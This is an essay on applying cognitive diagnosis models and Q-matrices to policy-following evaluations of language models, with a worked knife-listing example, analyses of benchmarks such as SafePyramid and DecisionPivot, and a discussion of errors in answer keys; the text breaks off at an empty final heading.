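# Diagnosing which skills a language model lacks in policy-following evaluations

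## What a policy-following score leaves out

A policy-following evaluation gives a language model a written policy and a case, and asks for the decision the policy requires. The evaluator compares each decision with an answer key and reports the share that match, called the total score. A total score of 60% shows how often the model failed but not why. The model may have overlooked the rule that governed a case, found the rule but mishandled an exception to it, or decided a case that the policy and the facts left open. Each of these faults needs a different fix. Cognitive diagnosis models (diagnosis models for short) are statistical models from educational testing that can be used to infer which skills a test-taker has or lacks from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

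Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public policy-following benchmarks and described their common form. Each scored question, or item, gives the model a policy, the facts of a case and a question to decide. The answer is an amount of money, a decision from a fixed list, an answer with conditions attached, or a request for more information. Unlike in tests of general knowledge or good conduct, the right answer has to follow from the supplied text, so changing the policy may change the right answer to the same case.

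Such tests are useful to social media companies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's, and they doubt that human moderators can apply texts of that size to every post. They had language models judge 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had also labelled by hand. Adding detailed enforcement rules to a prompt that named the forbidden categories made the models flag roughly half as many posts and agree better with the human labels.

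Guard models, which check conversations between users and AI assistants for forbidden content, are a closely related case. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes older guard models, such as Llama Guard, as shipping with their makers' list of harms, while newer ones, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, follow whatever policy the operator writes into the prompt. The paper's own classifier returns to a built-in policy, partly because reading a long policy for every message takes computing power. An operator who chooses the flexible kind presumably wants to know whether it follows the operator's policy.

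Customer-service agents act on accounts as well as judging text. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes one of the standard tests, τ²-bench, in which an agent works under a written airline, retail or telecom policy and must refuse some requests and carry out others. In regulated industries, the rulebook may come from outside the company. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, give the example of a bank under the European Union's investment rules. Its managers need to know whether a system does what their rulebook requires, and it is of little use to them to know only that the system is broadly well behaved.

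### Three ways to get a knife listing wrong

Take an online marketplace that uses a language model to review new listings under this policy:

1. Sellers may not list knives.
2. As an exception, verified sellers may list kitchen knives.
3. The reviewer returns one of three decisions: allow, remove, or ask for information. Asking is correct only when a missing fact could change the decision.

A seller lists a "fixed 15 cm blade, full tang, leather sheath, for hunting and camp use" without using the word "knife". The language model mistakes the item for camping gear, finds no rule against camping gear, and allows the listing when it should remove it. The model has failed at rule identification, the skill of finding which rules in a policy apply to a case and whether each is triggered. A model can also fail at this skill by applying a rule that isn't triggered, for instance when it removes a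 book about sharpening knives. A policy with two substantive rules leaves little to search through, but the Bluesky policy that Majumdar and colleagues assembled for their prompts has 177 rules, and only a few of those can matter to any one post.

Next, a verified seller lists a chef's knife. The language model correctly notes that it is a kitchen knife and that the seller is verified, but removes the listing because the marketplace bans knives, even though the exception should have overridden the ban. The search succeeded, but the model then failed at rule interaction, which is working out the result when exceptions, conditions or precedence make rules modify each other. Majumdar and colleagues found something similar between two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. On a group of posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen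 more often cited the exceptions. The disagreement seems to be about how a rule and its exceptions fit together, though the reasons a language model gives for a decision are weak evidence of how it got there, and the disagreement alone doesn't settle which model was right.

Now suppose the chef's knife comes from a seller whose record has a blank where the verification status should be. The listing stays up if the seller is verified and comes down if not, so the correct decision is to ask for the seller's status. A language model that removes or allows the listing without asking has assumed an answer the record doesn't give. It lacks sufficiency judgment, the skill of telling whether the policy and the stated facts settle the decision. Xiao and Cai call a decision like this underdetermined, meaning that the policy, question and case leave its outcome open.

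Asking whenever a field is empty is not the same as having the skill. If the hunting blade's verification status is blank, the right decision is to remove the blade at once, because the exception cannot apply to it whatever the status.

Evaluations can easily leave out sufficiency judgment. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for systems that moderate images, instructs its auditors to reject an item if the case is "too ambiguous for a reliable benchmark item". This makes the answer key cleaner, but an evaluator who discards every open case, and adds none on purpose, cannot measure whether a language model can recognise one. By contrast, the customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 cases, in most of which the agent must approve or refuse a request by rule or pass it to a manager, and the simulated customer's opening message leaves out the deciding facts. An agent that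 rules on that first message has ruled too early, even if its ruling is correct.

A single wrong decision rarely shows which skill failed. The language model that removed the verified seller's chef's knife might never have noticed the exception, which would be a failure of identification. It could also have noticed the exception and reached the same verdict because another skill failed. Telling these explanations apart takes several items that need different combinations of skills.

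### Two language models with 36 out of 60

Suppose an evaluator writes 60 items about the marketplace, ten each of six types. Three types require one skill and three require two. An item doesn't require a skill if it already includes what the language model would use that skill to work out, such as which rules apply. Two hypothetical language models, A and B, take the test.

| Skills the item type needs | A: correct out of 10 | B: correct out of 10 |
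|---|---|---|
| Identification | 9 | 9 |
| Interaction | 3 | 9 |
| Sufficiency | 9 | 3 |
| Identification and interaction | 3 | 9 |
| Identification and sufficiency | 9 | 3 |
| Interaction and sufficiency | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **36 of 60** | **36 of 60** |

Systems A and B tie at 60% on a leaderboard, but their scores by item type are quite different. A does badly on every type that involves interaction and well on everything else, while B does badly wherever an item needs sufficiency judgment. Both get 3 out of 10 in the last row, but for different reasons, which nobody could tell from that row alone.

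A and B therefore need different repairs. A's operator could rewrite the policy so that no rule modifies another ("remove a knife listing unless it is a kitchen knife and the seller is verified"), or have A report only which conditions hold and let ordinary software combine them. Neither change would help B much, because B combines rules well enough but decides cases even when a necessary fact is missing. The marketplace could make verification status a compulsory field, or require B to name the facts a decision depends on and check each against the record before it answers. The operator would have to try these changes to find out whether they work, but can't tell from the total score which to try first.

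The score also doesn't help in choosing between A and B. A marketplace whose seller records are always complete would rarely run into B's weakness, so it should choose B. One with incomplete records and few exceptions in its policy should probably choose A.

Benchmark designers have split their scores for some time, though mostly in other ways. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, ran three sets of test cases and scored rules about what to do separately from rules about what to avoid. They then averaged the six results into one number, so a language model that followed only the rules about what to avoid could score the same as one that followed only the rules about what to do. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated businesses, scores outcome and process separately. In its banking tasks, seven language models together reached the right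 outcome 94.29% of the time, but did so while obeying the process rules only 5.71% of the time. Rhodes and Singer refuse to issue a single figure because "one number hides how it was earned". They report how many obligations a system meets and how much of that compliance remains when users push against the rules.

These splits are informative, and the banking figures are alarming, but the splits still sort failures by what went wrong in the result. A process score counts a broken process rule the same way whether the agent never found the rule or found it and misjudged how it combined with another.

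### Profiles, requirements and luck

A skill profile marks each skill a test-taker has with a 1 and each skill it lacks with a 0. If the skills are listed in the order identification, interaction, sufficiency, A's profile is 1, 0, 1 and B's is 1, 1, 0. Three skills allow eight profiles. Treating a skill as either present or absent is a simplification, and whether it is a fair one depends on the language models and the items.

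To infer a profile, the evaluator has to state which skills each item requires. The Q-matrix records this in a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. The hunting blade gets the row 1, 0, 0. The chef's knife from a verified seller gets 1, 1, 0, because the language model must find both the ban and the exception and then fit them together. The profile is a conclusion about the language model, but it depends on the Q-matrix's claims about the items, which the evaluator makes beforehand and can get wrong.

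A test-taker's answers don't perfectly reflect its skills. The slip is the probability that a test-taker with every skill an item requires still answers it wrong. Model A, for example, has the skills that identification items require but missed one in ten. The guess is the probability that a test-taker lacking a required skill answers correctly. Model A got three out of ten interaction items right without the skill, which is roughly what luck would produce, since a blind choice among three possible decisions would be right about a third of the time.

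The word "guess" is a little misleading, however, because a model can answer correctly without the skill and without relying on chance. A language model that ignores exceptions and removes every knife will be right about every chef's knife from an unverified seller, and will look competent to an evaluator who wrote only such items.

The two profiles are easy to see in the table because its scores are tidy. Real evaluations are messier, since most items may need two skills at once, very few may need sufficiency judgment alone, and some may be much easier to get right by luck than others. A diagnosis model estimates which profile best explains all the answers together, allowing for slips and guesses.

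### From fractions to language models

Schools have long faced the problem that equal total scores can hide different weaknesses. Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, a 2003 portrait of the statistician whose work started much of this field, describes two students who both scored 500 on the verbal part of the SAT. Joe had trouble combining material from two passages and missed implicit main ideas. Nancy could not apply background knowledge and had a poor grasp of a text as a whole. Tatsuoka's method gave each student a report with its own advice.

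Tatsuoka published the method, which she called rule space, in 1983 to detect the wrong rules that students follow in arithmetic. Her *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (1985) used subtraction with negative numbers as its worked example, but fraction subtraction became the classic one. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (1987), she distinguished how many answers are right from which ones are right. A and B have the same number of right answers, but on different questions.

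The same work shows how students can get a right answer without the skill. When some seventh and eighth graders borrowed from the whole-number part of a mixed number, they subtracted one from it and added 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator was. This gives the correct result if the denominator is 10. Tatsuoka's remedy was to include at least one item with a different denominator, so that the wrong rule would produce a wrong answer.

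The Q-matrix also goes back to this work. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000), in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, take the sum of 2½ and 4²⁄₄ and list the skills a student needs for it: adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, and converting mixed numbers into improper fractions. In a Q-matrix, that problem's row would have a 1 in the column for each of those four skills. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) reanalyses a much-studied set of fraction data, which contains 536 middle school students' answers to 20 subtraction problems and a Q-matrix with eight skills. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (2013) lists the eight skills, which include finding a common denominator and reducing the answer to its simplest form. Even eight skills make 256 possible profiles.

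Researchers applied diagnosis models to language models in 2025 and 2026. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied one to 2,765 language models on competition mathematics. They cite two earlier studies, one from 2025 and one from 2026, in which experts specified the Q-matrix by hand. *Curriculum Brain* (2026), a paper from the education field, describes this manual work as the main barrier to using diagnosis models at scale, ahead of any statistical difficulty.

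## Building items that call on known skills

Each 1 in a Q-matrix is a claim that a test-taker needs a skill to get an item right without luck. Brief definitions of the three skills are too loose to support such claims. Suppose a verified seller lists a chef's knife and the record is complete. One annotator might say the item doesn't require sufficiency judgment, because nothing is missing, while another might say it does, because the language model has to notice that nothing is missing. The evaluator needs a test for each skill that two annotators can apply independently and get the same row.

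### A test for each skill

For rule identification, the annotator gives the row a 0 if the item already names every rule that the case triggers and makes clear that no others apply. Otherwise, the row gets a 1.

For rule interaction, the annotator works out what decision each triggered rule would lead to if it were the only rule in the policy. If these decisions conflict and the item doesn't explain how to reconcile them, the row gets a 1. The verified seller's chef's knife gets a 1 because the ban alone would lead to removal and the exception alone would lead to approval. The same knife from an unverified seller gets a 0 because the seller doesn't meet the terms of the policy's exception for kitchen knives, so only the ban is triggered.

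For sufficiency judgment, the annotator looks for a fact that some rule mentions and the record lacks. If there is one, the row gets a 1, even if the fact turns out not to matter, unless the item already explains whether it matters. The annotator then tries each possible value of the missing fact. If the decision changes, the language model should ask for the fact; otherwise it should decide at once. The annotator also repeats the interaction test for each value and marks a 1 for interaction if the rules conflict under any of them.

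This way of finding the correct decision is close to a definition in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which calls a mathematical or medical question answerable if its context supports exactly one valid answer. In a policy item, the evaluator can list and count the decisions that remain possible.

Annotators will still disagree about what counts as a stated fact. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had to settle this for Colorado unemployment claims in *Learning When Not to Decide*, with access to the state's training materials for human adjudicators. They treat a stated fact as true, without demanding proof, unless another stated fact contradicts it. An unstated fact stays unknown, so the lack of any mention of a warning letter isn't evidence that the employer never sent one. If the worker and the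 employer contradict each other on a point that decides the case, they treat that point as missing. They wrote these rules for language models, but the rules would work just as well for annotators.

A language model that asks for information too readily will also fail complete items, and these failures will look like a lack of some other skill. The evaluator can reduce this problem by adding a sentence to every item with a 0 for sufficiency, saying that the record contains all the facts the policy requires. However, a language model that relies on the sentence has only two decisions to choose between, so it will be right by luck more often.

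### Six kinds of item

Here is a Q-matrix for the six item types in the marketplace example, with a sample item for each. Rule 1 is the ban on knives and rule 2 is the exception for verified sellers of kitchen knives. The marketplace allows any listing that no rule forbids.

| Skills the item type needs | Identification | Interaction | Sufficiency | Sample item | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
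| Identification | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Fixed 15 cm blade, full tang, leather sheath"; seller unverified; record complete | Remove |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | 0 | A note that the listing triggers rules 1 and 2 and no others; record complete | Allow |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0 | 1 | A note that the policy comes down to "allow if the seller is verified, otherwise remove"; verification status blank | Ask |
| Identification and interaction | 1 | 1 | 0 | Chef's knife; seller verified; record complete | Allow |
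| Identification and sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 1 | "Folding steel tool with belt pouch, for camping"; seller unverified; no photo or category | Ask |
| Interaction and sufficiency | 0 | 1 | 1 | A note that the listing triggers rule 1, and also rule 2 if the seller is verified; verification status blank | Ask |

The folding tool could be a knife or a spade. If it's a knife, the ban applies and the exception can't, because the seller is unverified. The language model has to identify the relevant rule and notice that a fact about the tool is missing, but it doesn't have to weigh one rule against another. A chef's knife with a blank verification status requires all three skills. Items like this resemble real work, but they are less useful for diagnosis because a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three skills.

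The three rows with a 0 for identification are rules-supplied items, which give the language model the applicable rules so that it doesn't have to find them. An ordinary item, with just a policy and a case, always has a 1 in the identification column. If an evaluator used only ordinary items, a language model that lacked identification would fail nearly all of them, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether it could combine rules or spot a missing fact. Single-skill items for interaction and sufficiency therefore have to be rules-supplied. The sufficiency item must also supply the combined result, or the language model would need rule interaction to see why the blank matters. The mathematical guarantee that Liu and colleagues cite for their diagnosis method also assumes that every skill has some items that need it alone.

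Rules-supplied items are somewhat artificial. If the evaluator leaves the full policy in the prompt, a language model may search it again and reject the note. If the evaluator cuts the policy down to the relevant rules, the item may be easier just because it is shorter. It's probably worth writing some items both ways to check whether the scores differ.

A bigger problem is that the correct decisions in the table are too easy to predict. Whenever a listing triggers both rule 1 and rule 2, the exception in rule 2 applies, so a model that allows everything would get every interaction item right. The evaluator could add a fourth rule that bans listings of knives with blades over 25 cm, even under rule 2. The correct decision would then be removal when the note lists rules 1, 2 and 4 as triggered.

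The two versions form a contrast pair, meaning that they differ in one decisive detail and have different correct answers. To test sufficiency, that detail can be which field is blank. Under the note "allow if the seller is verified, otherwise remove", the language model should ask if the verification status is blank. If the status is "unverified" and the blade length is blank instead, it should remove the listing. Both records have one blank field, so a language model that asks whenever a field is blank will get only one right.

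In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) scored language models on groups of such items and gave credit only if every answer in a group was correct. In one pair, the question is whether a product's price plus shipping is less than 500.84 kronor. The total is 500.83 when shipping is 24.03, and 500.85 when shipping is 24.05. A language model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the cheaper version and 0.84 for the more expensive one. It answered yes to both, which was correct only for the cheaper version, so it got no credit for the pair.

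Group scoring is very effective against shortcuts. In the benchmark's family of items on amended agreements, a reader who ignores the facts of the case can get two thirds of the items right but completes only 1 group in 201. For diagnosis, though, group scoring halves the number of results from a set of pairs, and the evaluator has to give each pair a 1 for every skill that either member requires. If one member has a complete record and the other doesn't, a failure on the pair once again has several possible causes. It may be better to give the diagnosis model the separate answers and use the group score to look for shortcuts.

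### Whether sufficiency is one skill

Every open case so far has been open because a fact was missing. A case can also be open because the policy leaves a term undefined. Suppose an unverified seller lists a letter opener with a 15 cm steel blade, and the record gives its dimensions, material and purpose. The policy doesn't define "knife", and no further fact about the letter opener will settle whether it is one. Asking the seller for information would be pointless, since only the policy's owner can answer the question.

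Gu and colleagues' definition puts missing facts and silent or unclear policies in the same class, because in both cases the context doesn't support exactly one answer. But the two call for different responses, and a language model might manage one but not the other. It could mechanically check a record for blanks without noticing that a word in the policy is unclear. Afane and colleagues test only missing facts and leave unclear rules to other research. The marketplace evaluator should do the same, or add a fourth decision, "refer to the policy team", and give silent or unclear policies their own column in the Q-matrix.

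A language model can also identify a gap in a question and fail to act on it. Gu and colleagues gave questions with missing information to two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. A separate language model checked whether the written reasoning identified the gap, and the researchers then checked whether the reasoning model abstained, meaning it declined to commit to an unsupported answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the gap in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore answered in about 60% of the cases where they had identified the gap.

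Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters and marked the sentences of the written reasoning that dealt with missing information. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept reasoning, and abstained less reliably than both human participants and versions of the same models without the extra training in reasoning.

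If noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills, a single sufficiency column will combine them. But Gu and colleagues' results also suggest that acting on a gap depends heavily on instructions. When they told the two language models to check for missing information first and point out any they found, DeepSeek noticed the gap in 56.5% of cases and abstained in 52.7%, and Qwen noticed it in 72.8% and abstained in 65.8%. Without any training, both now abstained in at least 90% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. Noticing improved much less. However, Tsvilodub and colleagues also warned their language models that information might be missing, and abstention remained poor.

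The adjudication study shows how much results depend on the prompt. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law and withheld decisive facts from 56% of them. Four AI systems were given the relevant statutes and guidance, but on average they correctly withheld a decision in only 15% of the incomplete cases. The low figure may partly reflect the systems following the standard prompt, which asked them to "provide clear determination" and never mentioned that they could decline to decide.

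Instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing raised GPT 5.2's accuracy from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but lowered it from 85% to 68% on complete ones. One explanation is that GPT 5.2 could already tell the cases apart fairly well, and the instructions mainly made it more willing to withhold a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, from 8% to 44% on incomplete cases and from 84% to 90% on complete ones. Afane and colleagues then built a system on Sonnet that drew up a checklist of legal requirements, compared it with the stated facts and reviewed the result before deciding. It scored 89% on both kinds of case. Sonnet evidently had much of the ability already but didn't show it with the first prompt, though a system that requires the check no longer tests whether the language model would make it unprompted.

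For the marketplace, a single sufficiency column seems defensible as long as every prompt includes rule 3, which permits asking for missing information and specifies when that is the correct decision. The evaluator can check this by presenting some cases twice, once asking for the decision and once asking only whether a missing fact could change it. If a model often answers yes to the second question but still decides the case when asked for a decision, detecting a missing fact and acting on it need separate columns. This comparison is also better evidence than the written reasoning, since a model may detect a missing fact without mentioning it there. The models in the abstention studies were fairly small, and stronger ones may show a smaller difference between detecting and acting.

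### What two benchmarks cover

An evaluator may want to take items from an existing benchmark instead of writing them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the first two skills. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The language model under test has to list every rule the chatbot violated.

The easiest policies, at level 0, contain two kinds of rules. Decisive rules forbid or require something, and the conversation clearly shows whether the chatbot complied. Distractor rules concern the same subject but don't apply to anything the chatbot did. Level 1 keeps these and adds exception rules, which can excuse a violation, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable conduct into a violation. Level 2 rewrites the whole policy in the terminology of an invented regulatory system, so the language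 model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. At level 0, the chatbot breaks a rule against offering anonymisation as a way around consent. At level 1, an exception allows this because the conversation mentions a strict privacy law and the chatbot warned that anonymisation might not be enough. Another level 0 rule says that sample code must come with advice to consult a professional, which the chatbot gave. At level 1, a conditional rule adds that the chatbot must also warn of legal penalties if the user mentions a tight deadline. The user mentioned one and the chatbot didn't give the warning, so the second rule counts as kept at level 0 but broken at level 1.

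Level 0 therefore corresponds to the row 1, 0, 0 and level 1 roughly to 1, 1, 0. Level 2 requires the same two skills plus the ability to learn new terms, which would need another column. The table gives the share of cases in which two language models listed exactly the right rules, along with some features of the policies.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, exact match | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
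| Claude Opus 4.7, exact match | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Rules per policy, mean | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Tokens per case, mean | 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,300 |

The overall exact-match averages in the paper are nearly the same, at 34.9% for GPT-5.5 and 35.0% for Opus. The scores by level suggest that Opus is better at finding rules and GPT-5.5 is better at combining them. But these differences are only four or five points, and with somewhat under a thousand scored cases per level, chance alone could easily move each difference by two points or more.

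A more serious problem with treating the levels as skills is that policies get longer from level to level, and a single mistake about any rule prevents an exact match. If GPT-5.5 judged every rule independently and with the same accuracy, it would need about 96% accuracy per rule to get 54.0% of the level 0 cases entirely right. With the same accuracy on 28.7 rules, it would get about 33% of the level 1 cases right, slightly less than it actually did. The extra rules alone could therefore explain its whole decline, without any weakness in rule interaction. For Opus, the same calculation predicts 38% at level 1, well above its actual 30.4%. At level 2 it predicts around 30% for both models, so the invented terminology probably does cause real trouble. The calculation is crude, because some rules are harder than others and mistakes tend to occur together, but it shows that the drop between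 levels is weak evidence that a model lacks a particular skill. A different language model wrote the policies for each level, so differences in writing style could also contribute.

At level 0, most errors, often more than 90%, concern decisive rules. A typical mistake is to match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. Exception rules make up less than a fifth of the rules, but at level 1 they become the largest source of errors for most of the language models, a shift that length alone wouldn't produce.

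In these cases, Zhang and colleagues found that a common mistake was to apply an exception after seeing one phrase that resembled its condition, while missing context that showed it didn't apply. By the annotator's tests above, this is a failure of identification, not of rule interaction, because the model misjudged whether the case triggered a rule, even though that rule was an exception. A better example of failed interaction is a level 2 error in which GPT-5.5 listed the conditional rules themselves as violated, when it should have used them to decide whether *other* rules had been violated.

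The benchmark has no level that tests sufficiency judgment. By definition, each conversation contains enough evidence to settle every decisive rule, and human reviewers removed any case they found ambiguous. The benchmark also has no items that test interaction alone. Zhang and colleagues did run a variant that gathers the relevant context and asks about one rule at a time, but this is closer to a rules-supplied item.

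DecisionPivot covers some of what is missing. It has 13 families of 600 computer-generated items each, and two of the families are relevant here. In policy_case, the language model reads a policy of 4, 8 or 12 rules and a case, and has to approve, deny or escalate. A third of the items are plain, a third depend on an exception and a third depend on a statement of which rule takes precedence. The plain items would get the row 1, 0, 0 and the others 1, 1, 0. Because all three kinds occur with policies of each length, an evaluator can compare them without confounding length with interaction, which is a problem in SafePyramid.

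Escalating is one of the results that the rules can produce, just like denying. The policy also has a default outcome for cases that no rule covers, so there is always a prescribed answer, and "escalate" does not test sufficiency.

The other family, answerable_facts, does test whether the language model can tell that information is missing. The model reads a table of 20, 40 or 80 facts about invented organisations and judges whether they are enough to answer a question. The items come in pairs, one answerable and one not. To make the unanswerable one, Zhuang and colleagues replaced a necessary fact with either a different fact about the same organisation or a fact about an organisation with a similar name. The model only has to answer yes or no, so the items test whether it notices that a fact is missing separately from whether it acts on that. They also test search, because the model has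 to find the right rows in a long table.

A model's scores on the two families can differ widely. JEV-27B, a language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of options, completed 72.0% of the groups in answerable_facts but only 35.8% in policy_case. Part of that gap is due to chance, because random guessing completes a quarter of the yes-or-no pairs but only about 1 in 27 groups of three policy cases. Perplexity Decider completed 92.0% and 97.5%, respectively. Its developers say its training data includes generated exercises on policy applicability, so training on similar material may partly explain its high scores.

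Neither benchmark supplies the full Q-matrix. An evaluator could take the first and fourth rows from policy_case but would have to write most of the rules-supplied items.

### Ways to fill in the Q-matrix

The person who writes an item knows which skills it is supposed to require, but a second person should still fill in its row of the table without seeing the writer's answers. Two annotators can apply three yes-or-no tests to each of 60 marketplace items in about a day. They should compare their answers column by column, because overall agreement can hide a column on which they rarely agree. A disagreement often means that the item is unclear, and then it is better to rewrite the item than to take a vote.

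This becomes expensive with thousands of items, so an evaluator may prefer to have a language model apply the tests. But this tagger may lack the skill it is checking for. If it misses an exception, it will mark the item as not requiring interaction, and other language models that miss the same exception will then seem to lack a different skill. Giving the tagger the correct answer and the rules that lead to it should help.

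Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure to label rules. One language model wrote yes-or-no questions about each rule, three others answered them, and a majority vote determined whether the chatbot had violated the rule. Human experts checked a sample and agreed with more than 90% of the results. That figure doesn't directly apply to skill tags, because the labels recorded violations, but the combination of short questions, several taggers and a human check is sensible to copy.

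A third approach is to learn the Q-matrix from the answers. Liu and colleagues did this for 903 competition mathematics problems. They first converted each problem and its solution into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then sorted the embeddings into 28 clusters, treated each cluster as a skill and had a language model propose a name for each. This produced a draft Q-matrix in which every problem required exactly one skill.

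They then used the answers of 2,765 language models to revise the draft. Their method gives each entry a 90% prior probability of being correct, so a change becomes as likely as not when the observed answers are nine times as probable with it as without it. With so many models answering each problem, that ratio isn't hard to reach. For a problem about finding the shortest distance from a point to a curve, the draft listed only a skill related to the range of functions. The method added equation solving, which the solution does require. For another problem, the draft listed complex numbers because they appeared in the solution, and the method replaced this skill with equation solving and the range of functions.

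The method worked well in simulations where the true Q-matrix was known. Liu and colleagues gave it a draft matrix with a tenth of the entries replaced by coin flips, along with simulated answers to 1,000 items involving 30 skills. In one of the harder settings, it recovered 86% of the rows exactly with 500 test-takers and 98.5% with 1,000. But half of the simulated items required only one skill, which is a generous assumption for an existing policy benchmark. With the real mathematics data, a language model that supposedly had every skill a problem required still solved it only 53% of the time on average, so the 28 skills left much of the difficulty unexplained.

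For policy items, a more basic objection to starting from embeddings is that they mainly capture what a text is about. An item about a chef's knife with a verified seller and one about a chef's knife with a blank verification status have almost the same text and would very likely land in the same cluster, but only one requires sufficiency judgment. Items about knives would tend to go together, and so would items about refunds, whichever skills they required. The draft would then describe subjects instead of skills, and most of it would have to be corrected using the answers.

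Embeddings are therefore more promising for a large benchmark whose skills follow its subject matter, as they partly do in mathematics. For the marketplace, two annotators should fill in the table, and the evaluator can then use the language models' answers to look for doubtful entries. If models that do well on every other interaction item keep failing one, that item may require a skill that neither annotator noticed, and someone should reread it.

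## Checking that the answer key follows from the policy

Even a careful Q-matrix can't correct for a wrong answer key. Suppose a verified seller lists a chef's knife, and the person writing the key forgets the exception and enters "remove". A language model will then lose the point if it applies the exception correctly and gain it if it removes every knife.

### Nine wrong answers in a key of 60

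A third hypothetical model, C, has all three skills and gets nine out of ten on each item type when the key is right. Suppose the key is wrong on nine items that C decided correctly. The table compares nine such errors spread across the test with nine on items that require rule interaction.

| Skills the item type needs | Correct key | Errors spread out | Errors on interaction items |
|---|---|---|---|
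| Identification | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Interaction | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Sufficiency | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Identification and interaction | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Identification and sufficiency | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Interaction and sufficiency | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **54 of 60** | **45 of 60** | **45 of 60** |

C's total score falls from 90% to 75% in both cases, but only the errors on interaction items make C appear to lack a skill. Suppose every item has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.3, and C is known to have the other two skills. A right answer on an interaction item is then three times as likely if C has the third skill (0.9 against 0.3), and a wrong answer is seven times as likely if it doesn't (0.7 against 0.1). When an error in the key marks a right answer wrong, the evidence changes from a factor of 3 in favour of the skill to a factor of 7 against it, while the total score falls by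 less than two points.

In the last column, C has 18 right and 12 wrong answers on the 30 items that require interaction. That result is about 36 times as likely if C lacks the skill as if C has it (7¹² ÷ 3¹⁸). With the errors spread out, C has 22 right and 8 wrong, which is about 5,400 times as likely if C *has* the skill.

This calculation uses the same slip for every item. A diagnosis model that estimates each item's slip separately could assign very high slips to the nine bad items and so give their answers little weight. But estimating those slips would require answers from many other language models, enough of which have the skill.

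### Where the errors gather

Errors in published answer keys seem to be concentrated in the harder items. The best evidence comes from Xiao and Cai's audit of nine benchmarks. They worked from fixed copies of the published policies, cases, programs and scorers. For each fault, they had to identify the part that was wrong, produce a case that showed it, run a comparison to isolate the cause and work out the effect on scoring. They often checked only selected cases and had no domain experts, so the audit is better evidence of what kinds of fault occur than of how common they are.

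In RuleArena Tax, one of the nine, the model must calculate how much tax a person owes or should get back. On the tax form, the filer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is zero or less. The program that computed the answer key left out the step that replaces a negative result with zero. In one case, it subtracted $8,192 in credits from $7,102 in tax and carried the negative result forward, which produced a refund of $387. Under the form's rule, the taxpayer owes $703.

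Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key: 3 of 100 at the lowest level of complexity, 11 of 100 at the middle level and 13 of 100 at the highest. An evaluator who used the levels as a rough guide to skill would have wrongly blamed the language models for part of the drop in scores between levels.

Xiao and Cai then rescored saved answers from three language models. Haiku 5.5 rose from 209 to 224 correct, GPT6 Luna from 241 to 261, and Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220. Of the 61 newly accepted answers, 48 explicitly applied the floor. The floor changes the result of another rule, so answers that combined the two rules correctly had been counted as failures under the old key.

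OpenExempt, which tests whether models can work out how much of a debtor's property is protected from creditors, shows a similar pattern. Its program applies each exemption once, even where the benchmark's annotations allow a married couple to claim it twice. Xiao and Cai looked for second claims that the program had missed. They found none among 24 pairs of asset and exemption in the basic set, where every debtor is single, but 84 among 124 in the advanced set, where every debtor is married. They don't treat all 84 as confirmed legal errors, because the annotations could be wrong.

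Rerunning the OpenExempt program reproduces the published amounts, including the inconsistent ones, so a reproducible key can still be wrong. Even a correct final answer doesn't show that a program is sound. In a tax case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, Alice should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The program leaves out Alice and counts her father twice, which still gives the correct total of $4,000. If an evaluator built a contrast pair by removing the father, the same program would give Alice no exemption, so the new item's key would be wrong.

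Answer keys written by language models have their own typical faults. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined generated customer-service tasks whose expected behaviour scored badly against an airline's policy. Recurring problems included invented steps, forbidden actions and a failure to collect information that the policy required. A key with the last fault would penalise an agent for asking a necessary question, so the agent would appear to be poor at judging whether it has sufficient information.

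### When the scorer is at fault

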